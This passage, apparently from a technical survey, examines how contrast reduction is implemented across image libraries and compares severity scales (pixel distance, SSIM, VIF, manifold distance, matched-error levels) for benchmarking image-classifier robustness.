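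ImageNet-C computes a separate mean for the red, green and blue channels and shrinks each channel's values towards that channel's mean. This description is based on an adapted copy of the benchmark's code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, and YAMLE lists no changes to the contrast code. Keras, another machine-learning library, uses the same formula, according to RStudio's *layer random contrast*.

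The ImageNet-C and Pillow methods give visibly different results on strongly coloured pictures. For example, a picture of a meadow might have red, green and blue means of 90, 140 and 60. At α = 0.2, the ImageNet-C method keeps those means, so the faded picture is still clearly green. Pillow's method moves them to about 111, 121 and 105, which is close to grey. A classifier that recognises meadows partly by their colour may therefore score higher on the ImageNet-C version at the same α.

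Measuring contrast over all three colour channels together can also be misleading. If each channel of the meadow has a standard deviation of 50, the standard deviation of the pooled values is about 60. The ImageNet-C method with α = 0.2 reduces this to about 34, or 58% of the original, because it does not shrink the differences between the channel means. On the greyscale version, the RMS contrast falls to 20% of the original, as it should.

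Using a fixed mid-grey instead of the picture's mean saves computing time. *Contrast Implementation*, the documentation of a library for fast image processing, explains that a program must read the whole picture to find its mean before it can change any pixel. The library therefore uses a faster method by default in its combined operations and directs users who need PyTorch's exact output to a separate function. The drawback of mid-grey in a robustness test is that reducing contrast also brightens dark pictures and darkens bright ones.

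Scaling pixel values around zero is the choice that most affects what the test measures, because it changes brightness as well as contrast. The contrast function in MindSpore's *mindarmour.natural_robustness.transform.image*, a package for robustness tests, computes $\alpha x + \beta$, with β = 0 by default. With α = 0.2, a picture with a mean of 120 and an RMS contrast of 60 ends up with a mean of 24 and an RMS contrast of 12, so a fall in accuracy could come from either change. Pillow and PyTorch both provide this multiplication as their brightness control. At factor 0, the robustness package turns a picture black, while MindSpore's separate *AdjustContrast* function turns it solid grey.

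Setting $\beta = (1-\alpha)m$ removes the darkening by turning $\alpha x + \beta$ into the standard operation, so the tester must recompute β for each α. For example, fading towards a grey of 120 takes β = 96 at α = 0.2 and β = 60 at α = 0.5. The package's own usage example, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, maps a full-range picture to values between 1 and 26.5, which is nearly black.

Some libraries define the control number differently. In MMPretrain's *Contrast*, a magnitude of 0 leaves the picture unchanged and a negative one makes it greyer. By default, the function changes only half of the pictures and makes the magnitude negative half of the time, so the same setting leaves some pictures unchanged, lowers the contrast of others and raises it in the rest. In Keras, the number sets a range, so with a setting of 0.3 the library draws a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Like the random corner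 warps, these random changes suit training, but a tester should use one fixed factor instead.

### Rounding below 1 and clipping above it

For any α between 0 and 1, the new value lies between the old value and $m$, so it stays on the scale. But the picture can lose fine gradation. At its most severe setting, ImageNet-C uses a factor of 0.05, which reduces the 255 steps from black to white to 12.75. After rounding, a full-range picture keeps about 13 grey levels, each replacing about 20 of the original ones. Two neighbouring patches that differed by 10 levels may now look identical, and a smooth sky may break up into visible bands.

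This loss barely changes RMS contrast. If the exact value after fading is 3, rounding raises it only to about 3.01. Converting the rounding error back to the scale of the original picture gives a better measure of the damage. Rounding to whole numbers causes a typical error of 0.29 levels, and dividing by 0.05 gives 5.8, so the faded picture contains about as much error as an original with noise of 5.8 levels. The mildest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C code has a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 levels. By this measure, the loss from rounding at α = 0.05 is real but less than a third as large as the benchmark's mildest noise.

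A program avoids losing detail to rounding if it works in floating point, which allows fractions, and passes the result to the classifier unrounded. The change is then reversible, because $x = m + (x' - m)/\alpha$ recovers the original values almost perfectly. Even at α = 0.001 the picture contains all its detail, whereas an 8-bit version would be practically uniform. A floating-point test therefore measures only how well the classifier handles small differences between pixel values, while an 8-bit test also measures how well it handles missing detail.

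Software differs in whether it keeps fractional pixel values. PyTorch keeps the fractions in floating-point pictures but drops them in 8-bit ones, so 126.75 becomes 126. YAMLE converts the output of the ImageNet-C functions to 8 bits. A tutorial by Torch-Uncertainty, another machine-learning library, applies similar corruptions after converting the pictures to floating point. Two tests with α = 0.05 may therefore give the classifier different amounts of detail. The downloadable ImageNet-C pictures lose further detail through JPEG compression, which rounds the strength of each fine pattern to a fixed step. At low contrast, more patterns are weak enough to round to zero.

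A simple control separates the effect of missing detail from that of low contrast. The tester fades each picture with α = 0.05, rounds it, and then stretches it back with α = 20 around the same grey. The stretched picture has roughly its original contrast but only about 13 grey levels. If the classifier does well on these pictures and badly on the faded ones, rounding is not the main problem.

When α is above 1, clipping removes detail from the shadows and highlights. With $m$ = 120 and α = 2, every value below 60 would become negative and every value above 187.5 would exceed 255, so the program sets them to 0 and 255. Using floating-point images does not prevent this, because PyTorch clips them as well.

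PyTorch's documentation for *adjust_contrast* describes a factor of 2 as doubling the contrast, but this holds only if no pixels clip. Suppose a picture's pixel values are spread evenly from 16 to 224, with a mean of 120 and an RMS contrast of 60. At a factor of 2, about 39% of the pixels clip and the RMS contrast rises to 98 instead of doubling to 120. At a factor of 4, about 69% clip and it reaches only 114. A curve for raised contrast should therefore use the measured RMS contrast on its horizontal axis, or at least report the share of clipped pixels beside each factor.

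### Spacing the factors

Successive contrast reductions multiply, so fading a picture twice with α = 0.5, towards the same grey and without rounding, is the same as fading it once with α = 0.25. Equal ratios of α therefore produce equal amounts of fading. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 removes a tenth of the contrast, but lowering it by the same amount from 0.15 to 0.05 removes two-thirds of what is left. A logarithmic axis spaces equal ratios equally, and a convenient unit for it is the number of halvings, $h = -\log_2\alpha$, which is 1 at α = 0.5 and 2 at α = 0.25.

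Another reason to use a logarithmic axis is that uniform haze reduces the contrast of a distant object by the same ratio with every additional metre, so the number of halvings is proportional to the distance. (However, haze also brightens most pictures, because it fades the scene towards its own pale grey.) A logarithmic axis cannot show α = 0, but accuracy there can only be at chance. The axis is also a poor fit for raised contrast, because clipping reduces the effect of each further doubling of α.

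The table gives the ImageNet-C levels in this unit, using the factors from YAMLE's copy of the code. The RMS column is for a picture with an original contrast of 60, and the grey levels are for one that originally ran from black to white.

| Level | Contrast factor α | Halvings | RMS contrast | Grey levels left | α for pictures of 32 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 24 | about 102 | 0.75 |
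| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 18 | about 77 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 12 | about 51 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 6 | about 26 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 3 | about 13 | 0.15 |

The levels are unevenly spaced. Level 1 removes 60% of the contrast, so the benchmark contains nothing between an untouched picture and a strongly faded one. Contrast falls by only 0.4 halvings from level 1 to level 2, but by a full halving at each of the last two steps. A plot of accuracy against level number would therefore make a classifier whose accuracy falls steadily with each halving seem to get worse faster at the end. The version for small pictures uses gentler factors, and its level 3 has the same α as level 1 for large pictures.

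Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast can be high or low depending on the lighting and the object's colour, but all five factors in their benchmark are below 1, so they only lower contrast.

Other ImageNet-C corruptions also have gaps. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared nine of them with images made from evenly sampled strengths. On its scale of visual change, ImageNet-C's defocus-blur images all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, which left both ends of the range untested. For contrast, a tester can easily fill the gap by dividing the strength by √2 at each step, which gives 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and so on down to about 0.04.

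A higher level number does not always mean a stronger change. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured a different set of transforms, including one called "Linear Contrast Change", on photographs from the COCO collection. On an index where 0 means identical to the original, levels 1, 2 and 4 scored above 0.99 while levels 3 and 5 scored below 0.01, so the highest level was one of the two mildest by this measure.

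The reported pixel error at level 1 corresponds to about 90% of the full range from black to white. Fading a picture to its own mean can't cause a typical error above 50%, so a programming fault, such as confusing the 0–1 and 0–255 scales, seems more likely than a real contrast change. Measuring the RMS contrast of a few output pictures at each level would expose such a fault before they are used to test a classifier.

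### A fixed factor or a fixed final contrast

The same α produces different final contrasts in different images. For example, α = 0.2 would reduce the RMS contrast of a sunlit market scene from 70 to 14 and that of a misty harbour from 20 to 4. At α = 0.3, the market would have a contrast of 21, still slightly more than the unaltered harbour.

Alternatively, one can choose a final contrast $c$ and give each picture its own factor, $\alpha_i = c/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the picture's original RMS contrast. For a target of 10, α is 0.14 for the market and 0.5 for the harbour. Both pictures then have the same RMS contrast, although the market has lost 86% of its original contrast and the harbour 50%.

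A fixed factor shows what happens when every scene loses the same proportion of its contrast, as when a film of dirt covers the lens, and it preserves the natural differences between pictures. A fixed target shows how much contrast the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier recognises both scenes whenever their RMS contrast is at least 5 and fails below that. With a fixed factor, it stops recognising the harbour below α = 0.25 and the market below α = 0.07, so its accuracy over many such pictures declines gradually as α is reduced. With a fixed target, its accuracy drops all at once when the target falls below 5.

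Fixed targets are a problem at mild levels, where some pictures start with less contrast than the target. A target of 40 would require α = 2 for the harbour, which raises its contrast and may clip it. If such pictures are left unchanged, the pictures no longer all have the same contrast. If they are dropped only at the levels above their original contrast, different points on the curve come from different pictures. A cleaner method is to set the highest target first, keep only the pictures whose original contrast is at least that high, and use those pictures at every level. The test then omits naturally misty scenes, which may matter most to a user.

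Even giving images the same RMS contrast does not make their subjects equally visible. A white gull in front of a pale cliff is faint, but a dark sea below them can give the whole picture a high RMS contrast. Lowering that contrast to a fixed target would make the gull fainter still, possibly until it merges with the cliff. Equalising the subject's contrast requires knowing which pixels belong to it, and a category label does not provide that.

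## Severity scales computed from the pictures

Corner displacement puts tilts from different cameras on one axis, and halvings do the same for contrast factors, but no arithmetic turns one unit into the other. A tester who wants to say that a classifier copes better with tilt than with fading needs a severity scale, which maps both transforms onto a common axis. The cheapest way to build one is to measure how much each transform changes the pictures, without running a classifier. (Matched-error scales use a classifier's mistakes instead.)

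### What a severity scale must do

A useful scale meets four requirements:

- an untransformed picture has severity zero;
- severity rises whenever the transform gets stronger;
- the tested severities run from no change to the point of failure, without large gaps;
- a given severity means the same thing under every transform.

Equal severities of tilt and fading must be equal by a measure that doesn't depend on the classifier under test, such as how much information the picture has lost or how hard people find it to read. If equal severities had to reduce every classifier's accuracy by the same amount, the test could never find a classifier that is weaker against tilt than against fading.

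Hand-picked levels from 1 to 5 guarantee at most the first two requirements. The clean picture serves as level 0, and designers normally make each level stronger than the last. The faulty "Linear Contrast Change" levels show that this ordering still needs checking. ImageNet-C does not meet the third requirement, because it has no mild contrast levels, or the fourth, because its level numbers are not equivalent across corruptions.

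A tester who measures severity by corner displacement or halvings can meet the first three requirements by starting at zero and increasing it in small steps until accuracy is near chance. The fourth requirement is the reason to look for a measurement that applies to any pair of pictures.

### Pixel distance

The simplest candidate is the root-mean-square difference between the original pixel values $x_i$ and the new ones $x'_i$:

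$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

Take a picture with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and fade it towards its mean with contrast factor α. Each pixel changes by $(\alpha - 1)(x_i - \mu)$, so

$$D_{\text{contrast}} = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma.$$

Removing all the contrast therefore gives a distance of exactly $\sigma$, and no weaker fade can exceed it.

Now warp the picture instead, and suppose that the warped version keeps the same mean and standard deviation, as it roughly does when there is no empty border. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the old and new values at the same position, which is 1 if they agree everywhere and 0 if they are unrelated. Expanding the square gives $D^2 = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2$, and so

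$$D_{\text{warp}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

A warped picture and a blank grey rectangle are equally far from the original when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. At lower correlations, the warped picture is further away, even if anyone can still read it.

Small shifts can lower the correlation this far. If a picket fence's brightness varies as a sine wave that repeats every 24 pixels, sliding it sideways by 4 pixels, less than 2% of the width of a 224-pixel picture, gives $\rho = \cos 60° = 0.5$. That slide produces the same pixel distance as erasing the fence. At 12 pixels the light and dark bars swap places and the distance is $2\sigma$. At 24 pixels the bars line up again and the distance returns to zero, so pixel distance fails the second requirement as well. Photographs contain patterns of many widths and rarely line up again so exactly, but their fine textures lose correlation just as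 quickly. The 20° tilt in the earlier example moved the corners by about 25 pixels, much farther than the 4-pixel slide.

Pixel distance also fails when the subject stands alone on a black background. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017) gives an example adapted from *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), in which one copy of a shape is moved 50 pixels and another is turned by 90°. Both copies are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although the turn is clearly the greater change. Fawzi and Frossard explain that neither copy overlaps the original shape, and without overlap the distance no longer depends on where the shape has gone. The parameters can't be compared directly either, because 50 pixels and 90° have no common unit.

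Pixel distance is also a poor axis for contrast on its own. The five ImageNet-C levels have pixel distances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 times $\sigma$. The step from level 4 to level 5 is the smallest, yet it halves the remaining contrast.

### Structural similarity, VIF and learned distances

Image-quality metrics try to follow human judgement more closely than pixel distance does. Structural similarity, which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004, compares small patches at matching positions. For patches with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the score is

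$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The metric averages this over all patches, and identical pictures score 1.

If a patch keeps its mean, the first fraction equals 1. Without the constants, a contrast change then scores $2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$, and a warp that preserves the patch's standard deviation scores $\rho$. A blank patch scores about 0, so a warped patch with a correlation of 0.4 now scores higher than a blank one, as it should. But the fence shifted by 12 pixels scores −1, which is still lower than a blank patch.

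Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information about the original a viewer could extract from the changed picture, divided by how much they could extract from the original itself. As *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* explains, the calculation splits both pictures into patterns of different sizes and directions. It models the change to each pattern as a weakening plus random noise, and the viewer's visual system as a further source of noise.

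For a single pattern, the ratio is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{v+1}\right)}{\ln(1+S)}.$$

Here $S$ is the variance of the pattern in units of the viewer's noise, $g$ is the factor that weakens the pattern, and $v$ is the variance of the added noise in the same units. A contrast change has $g = \alpha$ and $v = 0$. With $S = 100$, halving the contrast three times lowers VIF from 1 to 0.71, then 0.43, then 0.20. These steps are fairly even, much more so than the steps in pixel distance.

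VIF is unsuitable for warps because its formula has no term for movement. It treats a pattern that has moved as a weakened pattern with added noise, with $g = \rho$ and $v = (1-\rho^2)S$. For each of the three measures, the table gives the contrast factor that would receive the same score as a warp, using $S = 100$ for VIF.

| Correlation after the warp | Same pixel distance | Same structural similarity | Same VIF |
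|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.63 | α = 0.20 |
| 0.7 | α = 0.23 | α = 0.41 | α = 0.10 |
| 0.5 | α = 0 | α = 0.27 | α = 0.06 |

A slight perspective warp that leaves a correlation of 0.9 with the original image is as severe as removing 80% of the contrast when measured by visual information fidelity (VIF), but only as severe as removing 37% when measured by structural similarity. A tester could therefore make a classifier look strong or weak against perspective warps, relative to contrast loss, just by choosing the metric.

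Aligning the two pictures before comparing them doesn't solve the problem, because it undoes the tilt and leaves only the blur and the lost edges to measure. A clean tilt would then have a severity close to zero at any angle.

Learned perceptual distances tolerate misalignment better. They compare a trained neural network's internal responses to the two pictures instead of comparing the pixels. LPIPS, a widely used example, compares responses position by position, but each response covers a region of the picture, so a movement of a pixel or two matters less. DISTS relies partly on averages over the whole picture, so it tolerates more movement, particularly in textures such as grass. But according to the visually-continuous study, the range of changes such metrics can handle may depend unpredictably on their training data. Many of these metrics also use networks originally trained as classifiers,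 so a scale built on one may share the blind spots of the classifier under test.

### A robustness test scaled by VIF

The researchers behind *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* chose VIF because its mathematical definition makes clear which changes it covers. They define the severity of a change as

$$v = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{VIF}),$$

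which is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 when no visual information is left. They measure this separately for every picture, because the same parameter can have opposite effects. Brightening makes the objects in a bright photograph harder to see and those in a dark one easier.

Their test covers 14 corruptions. Nine come from ImageNet-C, four from an image-augmentation library and one, uniform noise, from an earlier comparison of people with networks. None changes contrast alone. For each corruption, the researchers drew strengths at random from the whole range of the parameter, made 50,000 pictures and computed $v$ for each. They sorted the pictures into 40 equal bins of severity, measured the accuracy in each bin and fitted a smooth falling curve. The classifier's score is the average height of that curve, with all severities weighted equally.

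This procedure also shows how much of the severity range hand-picked levels cover. The researchers counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 pictures, and compared their pictures with those in ImageNet-C. The table starts with the corruptions for which the two sets differ most.

| Corruption | Share of the scale that ImageNet-C covers | Share that random strengths cover |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
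| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many pictures per corruption, so a shortage of pictures does not explain its gaps. Choosing strengths at random also leaves gaps, most of all for shot noise, where the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter and few draws give a mild effect. A tester can avoid these gaps by spacing strengths evenly in severity instead of in the parameter.

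The gaps in ImageNet-C's range of severities changed the ranking of classifiers. ImageNet-C contains almost no Gaussian-noise pictures with a severity below 0.5, so its scores mostly reflect heavy noise. Two networks trained with the NoisyMix method had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better over the full range. Of two other networks, both trained on artificially stylised photographs, the one with the higher ImageNet-C accuracy had the lower score on the continuous scale.

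To find out how severity affects human accuracy, the researchers recruited 7,718 participants online. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on clean ones. For every corruption, accuracy fell slowly at first as severity rose, then much faster beyond a turning point, which was about 0.8 for uniform noise.

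None of the 21 networks, all from 2024 or earlier, matched human accuracy across the whole severity range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three were more accurate than people at severities above 0.85, where little visible information is left. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 pictures distorted at random strengths narrowed the gap. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy under glass blur from 0.468 to 0.647, though training on the test distortion would be expected to help.

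The human curves also provide a check on the fourth requirement. The curves for the four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five kinds of blur, so equal severity meant equal difficulty for people within each group. Between the groups, the curves turned down at different severities and fell at different rates. VIF puts similar changes on a common scale, but a severity of 0.7 does not represent the same difficulty even across the pixel-level changes it was designed for.

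The study states that its method covers only pixel-level corruption and that geometric changes need a different metric. The method could handle reduced contrast, which simply weakens every pattern. Raised contrast is a problem because VIF can exceed 1 when a change makes the picture clearer, and the formula then sets the severity to zero. The study justifies this by saying that such changes do not make recognition harder for people. Applying this to classifiers is an assumption that a test of raised contrast should check.

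### Distance along the set of transformed pictures

Fawzi and Frossard designed their distance for geometric changes. They treat each picture as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Rotating or shifting a picture moves its point along a curve, and if several parameters vary, the transformed versions form a curved surface. Pixel distance is the straight-line distance between two versions. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure along the surface, adding up the small pixel distances between successive versions.

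For a route $\gamma$ that starts at the original picture ($t = 0$) and ends at the transformed one ($t = 1$), the length is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\| dt.$$

The severity of a transform is the length of the shortest such route divided by $\|I\|$, the norm of the original picture (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). For the picket fence, the distance measured along the slide keeps growing, from $1.05\sigma$ after 4 pixels to $3.1\sigma$ after 12 and $6.3\sigma$ after 24, even though the pixel distance had fallen back to zero at 24 pixels.

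The Manitest algorithm finds the least severe transform that changes a classifier's prediction. It lays a grid over the parameters, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9° for rotations, and starts from the untransformed picture. It repeatedly moves to the unvisited grid point nearest the start, runs the classifier on the picture transformed that way, and updates the distances to the neighbouring points. The search stops when the prediction changes. Because the algorithm visits points in order of distance, no closer grid point can have changed the prediction. The classifier's score is the average distance at which the search stops over many pictures.

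On handwritten digits, Fawzi and Frossard found that classifiers with nearly equal accuracy could have different scores. A small convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and a score of 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier built on fixed filters had an error rate of 0.8% and a score of 2.1. Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the training digits raised a simpler classifier's score by about half, enough to overtake the convolutional network, which had no such training. On small colour photographs, a three-layer network scored much higher than a two-layer one, although its error rate was only slightly lower (22.7% against 25.0%). For a typical photograph, the smallest transform that changed the three-layer network's answer was hardly visible.

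The cost of the search grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which rules out the eight of a full homography. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with an algorithm called ManiFool, which works as follows:

1. Compute which small change to the pixels would most reduce the lead of the current category over a chosen rival.
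2. Keep only the part of that change that a warp of the allowed type can produce.
3. Apply a small warp in that direction and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat until the answer changes, then do the same for other likely rivals and keep the shortest warp found.

ManiFool also estimates distance with less computation, by splitting the final warp into small steps along a direct route and summing the pixel distances between successive steps. The direct route may not be the shortest, but Kanbak compared the two methods on 600 random shifts of digits and found that their distances had a correlation of 0.9988.

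For transforms with four parameters, Kanbak and colleagues got almost the same average score from ManiFool as from Manitest (1.26 against 1.25) in about a tenth of the time. However, ManiFool can get stuck before it finds a transform that changes the classifier's answer. In Kanbak's thesis, an earlier version found a shift that changed the answer for only 61% of digits, though it succeeded for 99% when it could use any homography.

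ManiFool searches for the worst warp for each picture, but Kanbak and colleagues also used the distance as the severity scale for a test with random warps. They scaled each warp until its distance reached a chosen value between 0 and 10, and recorded how often the network's answer changed. The threshold severity was the distance at which half of the answers had changed. They tested AlexNet and several VGG and ResNet networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten warps per picture at each distance. Within each family, deeper networks withstood stronger warps, both random and worst-case. The overall order of the networks depended on the test, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better than the VGG networks against random warps. That dependence matters more today than the order itself, because the networks date from 2015 or earlier.

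Distance along the surface works well for comparing one warp with another, but it does not help to compare a warp with a contrast change, and in one respect it makes that comparison worse. Fading moves every pixel value in a straight line towards the reference grey, so the distance along the surface equals the pixel distance, and removing all contrast still gives $\sigma$. After division by the norm of the picture, no fade towards the mean can exceed 1, but warps have no such limit. In one of Kanbak's ImageNet examples, the homography that changed the network's classification had a distance of 4.2, even though the algorithm had looked for a small one. On this scale, that warp would be more than four times as severe as removing all contrast.

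A tester could remove the ceiling by dividing each small step by the picture's remaining contrast. Each halving of contrast then adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the score, and the fence's 4-pixel slide, at 1.05, equals about one and a half halvings. But the score depends heavily on fine detail. The same slide would score twice as much if the fence's bars were half as wide, and there is no obvious reason why a classifier should find that fence twice as hard to recognise.

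### Whether picture measurements predict errors

The scales so far all compare the transformed picture with its original. No-reference metrics score a picture on its own, so misalignment between the two can't affect them. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tests whether four of these metrics predict a classifier's mistakes. CLIP-IQA and ARNIQA are neural networks, BRISQUE uses the statistics of natural photographs, and total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

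Drenkow and Unberath computed each metric for all the ImageNet-C pictures and recorded whether three classifiers named them correctly. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict a correct answer from the quality score, and tested it on pictures held back from the fitting. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correctly named picture receives a higher predicted chance of success than a wrongly named one. AUC ranged from 0.477 to 0.599 across the twelve combinations of metric and classifier, where random guessing gives 0.5.

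Averaging over many pictures helped only a little. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and level, the rank correlation between mean quality and accuracy ranged from 0.007 to 0.429. Fitting a separate model for each of the 1,000 categories, in case some are harder, gave a mean AUC of 0.565.

Drenkow and Unberath also offer a theoretical reason. The quality score and the classifier's answer both depend on the picture, but neither influences the other, so they need not agree unless both respond to the same features. This argument is inconclusive because they may well do so, and the experiment is stronger evidence. However, the experiment pooled all the corruptions, so it does not show whether a metric can correctly order different strengths of a single transform. It also did not include VIF or any other metric that uses the original, which a tester in a graded test always has. The result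 is strong evidence against using these four scores to equate one kind of degradation with another.

A more direct test of the fourth requirement is to give two degradations the same measured severity and compare the errors. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) came close to this for detectors used to find missing people in drone photographs. It applies nine corruptions at three levels each. For eight of them, a stated picture measurement, such as RMS contrast or mean brightness, must rise or fall steadily from level to level on a fixed set of 20 photographs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no usable measurement for rain, so they relied on the number of streaks.

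Two of the corruptions, grey smoke and brown dust, are hazes that follow the same optical formula, $I = Jt + A(1-t)$, where $J$ is the clear scene, $A$ is the colour of the haze and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. This is the standard contrast operation, with $t$ as the contrast factor and $A$ as the reference grey, except that $t$ varies across the picture. At the strongest level, smoke and dust have nearly the same average $t$ (about 0.25 and 0.24) and RMS contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the YOLOv11 detector detected 39.1% of the people through the smoke and only 5.8% through the dust.

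The comparison has weaknesses. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured contrast on photographs from one collection and tested the detector on another. The detector also had a fixed confidence threshold, so a modest drop in its confidence could make it miss many people at once. The dust differs from the smoke in its colour, its variation across the picture and its coarse grain, any of which could explain part of the gap. But RMS contrast measures none of these differences, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against using their measurements to equate one corruption with another. If a single number cannot match the severity of two hazes that both lower contrast, it is unlikely to match the severity of a contrast loss with that of a tilt.

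## Severity scales set by a reference model, by people or by conditions of use

A tester can also match tilts with contrast losses without measuring the pictures. A tilt and a contrast loss then count as equally severe if they lower a chosen classifier's accuracy by the same amount, if they make the pictures equally hard for people to classify, or if they are equally common where the classifier will be used. These rules usually match a given tilt with different contrast losses, so the choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

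### Matching strengths by a classifier's errors

Hand-set levels can differ greatly in difficulty. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, one kind of blur degraded performance by 18% at the light level and 182% at the high level, while the effect of several other corruptions increased only slightly between levels. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On average, the strongest level of darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest level of frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

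A matched-error scale removes such differences for one fixed classifier, the reference model. The tester builds the scale in four steps:

1. Measure the reference model's accuracy on clean pictures and at several strengths of each transform.
2. Choose a few accuracy losses, such as 10 and 25 percentage points, as the severity levels.
3. Find the strength of each transform that causes each loss, interpolating between the measured points.
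4. Test the other classifiers at those strengths.

In an invented example, the reference model scores 80% on clean pictures. Its accuracy falls to 76%, 66% and 46% at contrast factors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and to 70% and 55% at tilts of 30° and 45°.

A 10-point loss means an accuracy of 70%, which the model reaches at a tilt of exactly 30°. On the contrast curve, 70% lies six-tenths of the way from 76% to 66%. Interpolating in log α, the tester goes six-tenths of a halving below 0.4:

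$$\alpha = 0.4 \times 2^{-0.6} \approx 0.26.$$

A 25-point loss means an accuracy of 55%, which the model reaches at 45°. On the contrast curve, this lies 11/20 of the way from 66% to 46%, so $\alpha = 0.2 \times 2^{-0.55} \approx 0.14$. The finished scale is:

| Loss for the reference model | Contrast factor α | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 0° |
| 10 points | 0.26 | 30° |
| 25 points | 0.14 | 45° |

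Suppose another classifier scores 82% on clean pictures, 76% at α = 0.26 and 66% at a 30° tilt. It loses 6 points to low contrast and 16 to tilt, while the reference model loses 10 to each. It is more robust than the reference model to low contrast and less robust to tilt. The scale cannot show whether the reference model itself is weaker against one of the two, because the severities were chosen to make its losses equal.

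Matching is least precise at mild levels, where accuracy hardly changes. With a thousand test images, a measured loss can easily be off by one point. In the example, an error of that size shifts the contrast factor within a range of 0.25 to 0.28 for a 10-point loss, but 0.50 to 0.80 for a 2-point loss.

### How ImageNet-C-bar matched its errors

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used a looser form of matching to build ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They were testing whether training methods that did well on ImageNet-C would also do well on unfamiliar corruptions. For a fair comparison, the new set had to be about as hard as the old one.

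They began with 30 candidate corruptions at ten strengths each. For each corruption, they formed groups of five strengths with errors spread about as widely as those of the ImageNet-C levels. They then combined ten groups at a time and kept only combinations whose average error on a baseline model was within 1% of the ImageNet-C average. From these, they selected the corruptions furthest from ImageNet-C, as measured by a network's internal responses. They note that without the limit on error, a search for distant corruptions would probably have picked the most destructive ones.

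A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set, but its error on individual new corruptions ranged from 32.4% to 84.7%. A tester who wants to compare tilt with contrast must therefore match each transform separately at every level.

The match held fairly well for five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, whose errors on the two sets differed by 0.1 to 3.4 points, but it failed for some networks that did rely mainly on it. A network trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set. Its lead over ordinary training was 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but 1.1 points on the new set.

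Mintun and colleagues explain such failures by how similar the augmentations are to the corruptions. They trained a network on small images with 512 combinations of nine simple transforms. For each combination, they measured how close its nearest sample came to each corruption, again using a network's internal responses. A closer sample usually meant a lower error on that corruption, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the small-image version of ImageNet-C.

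An augmentation could help against a corruption produced by a different operation. Geometric augmentations, which can lay shifted copies of a picture over each other, helped against motion blur, but colour changes did not. The network also needed very few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained it on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

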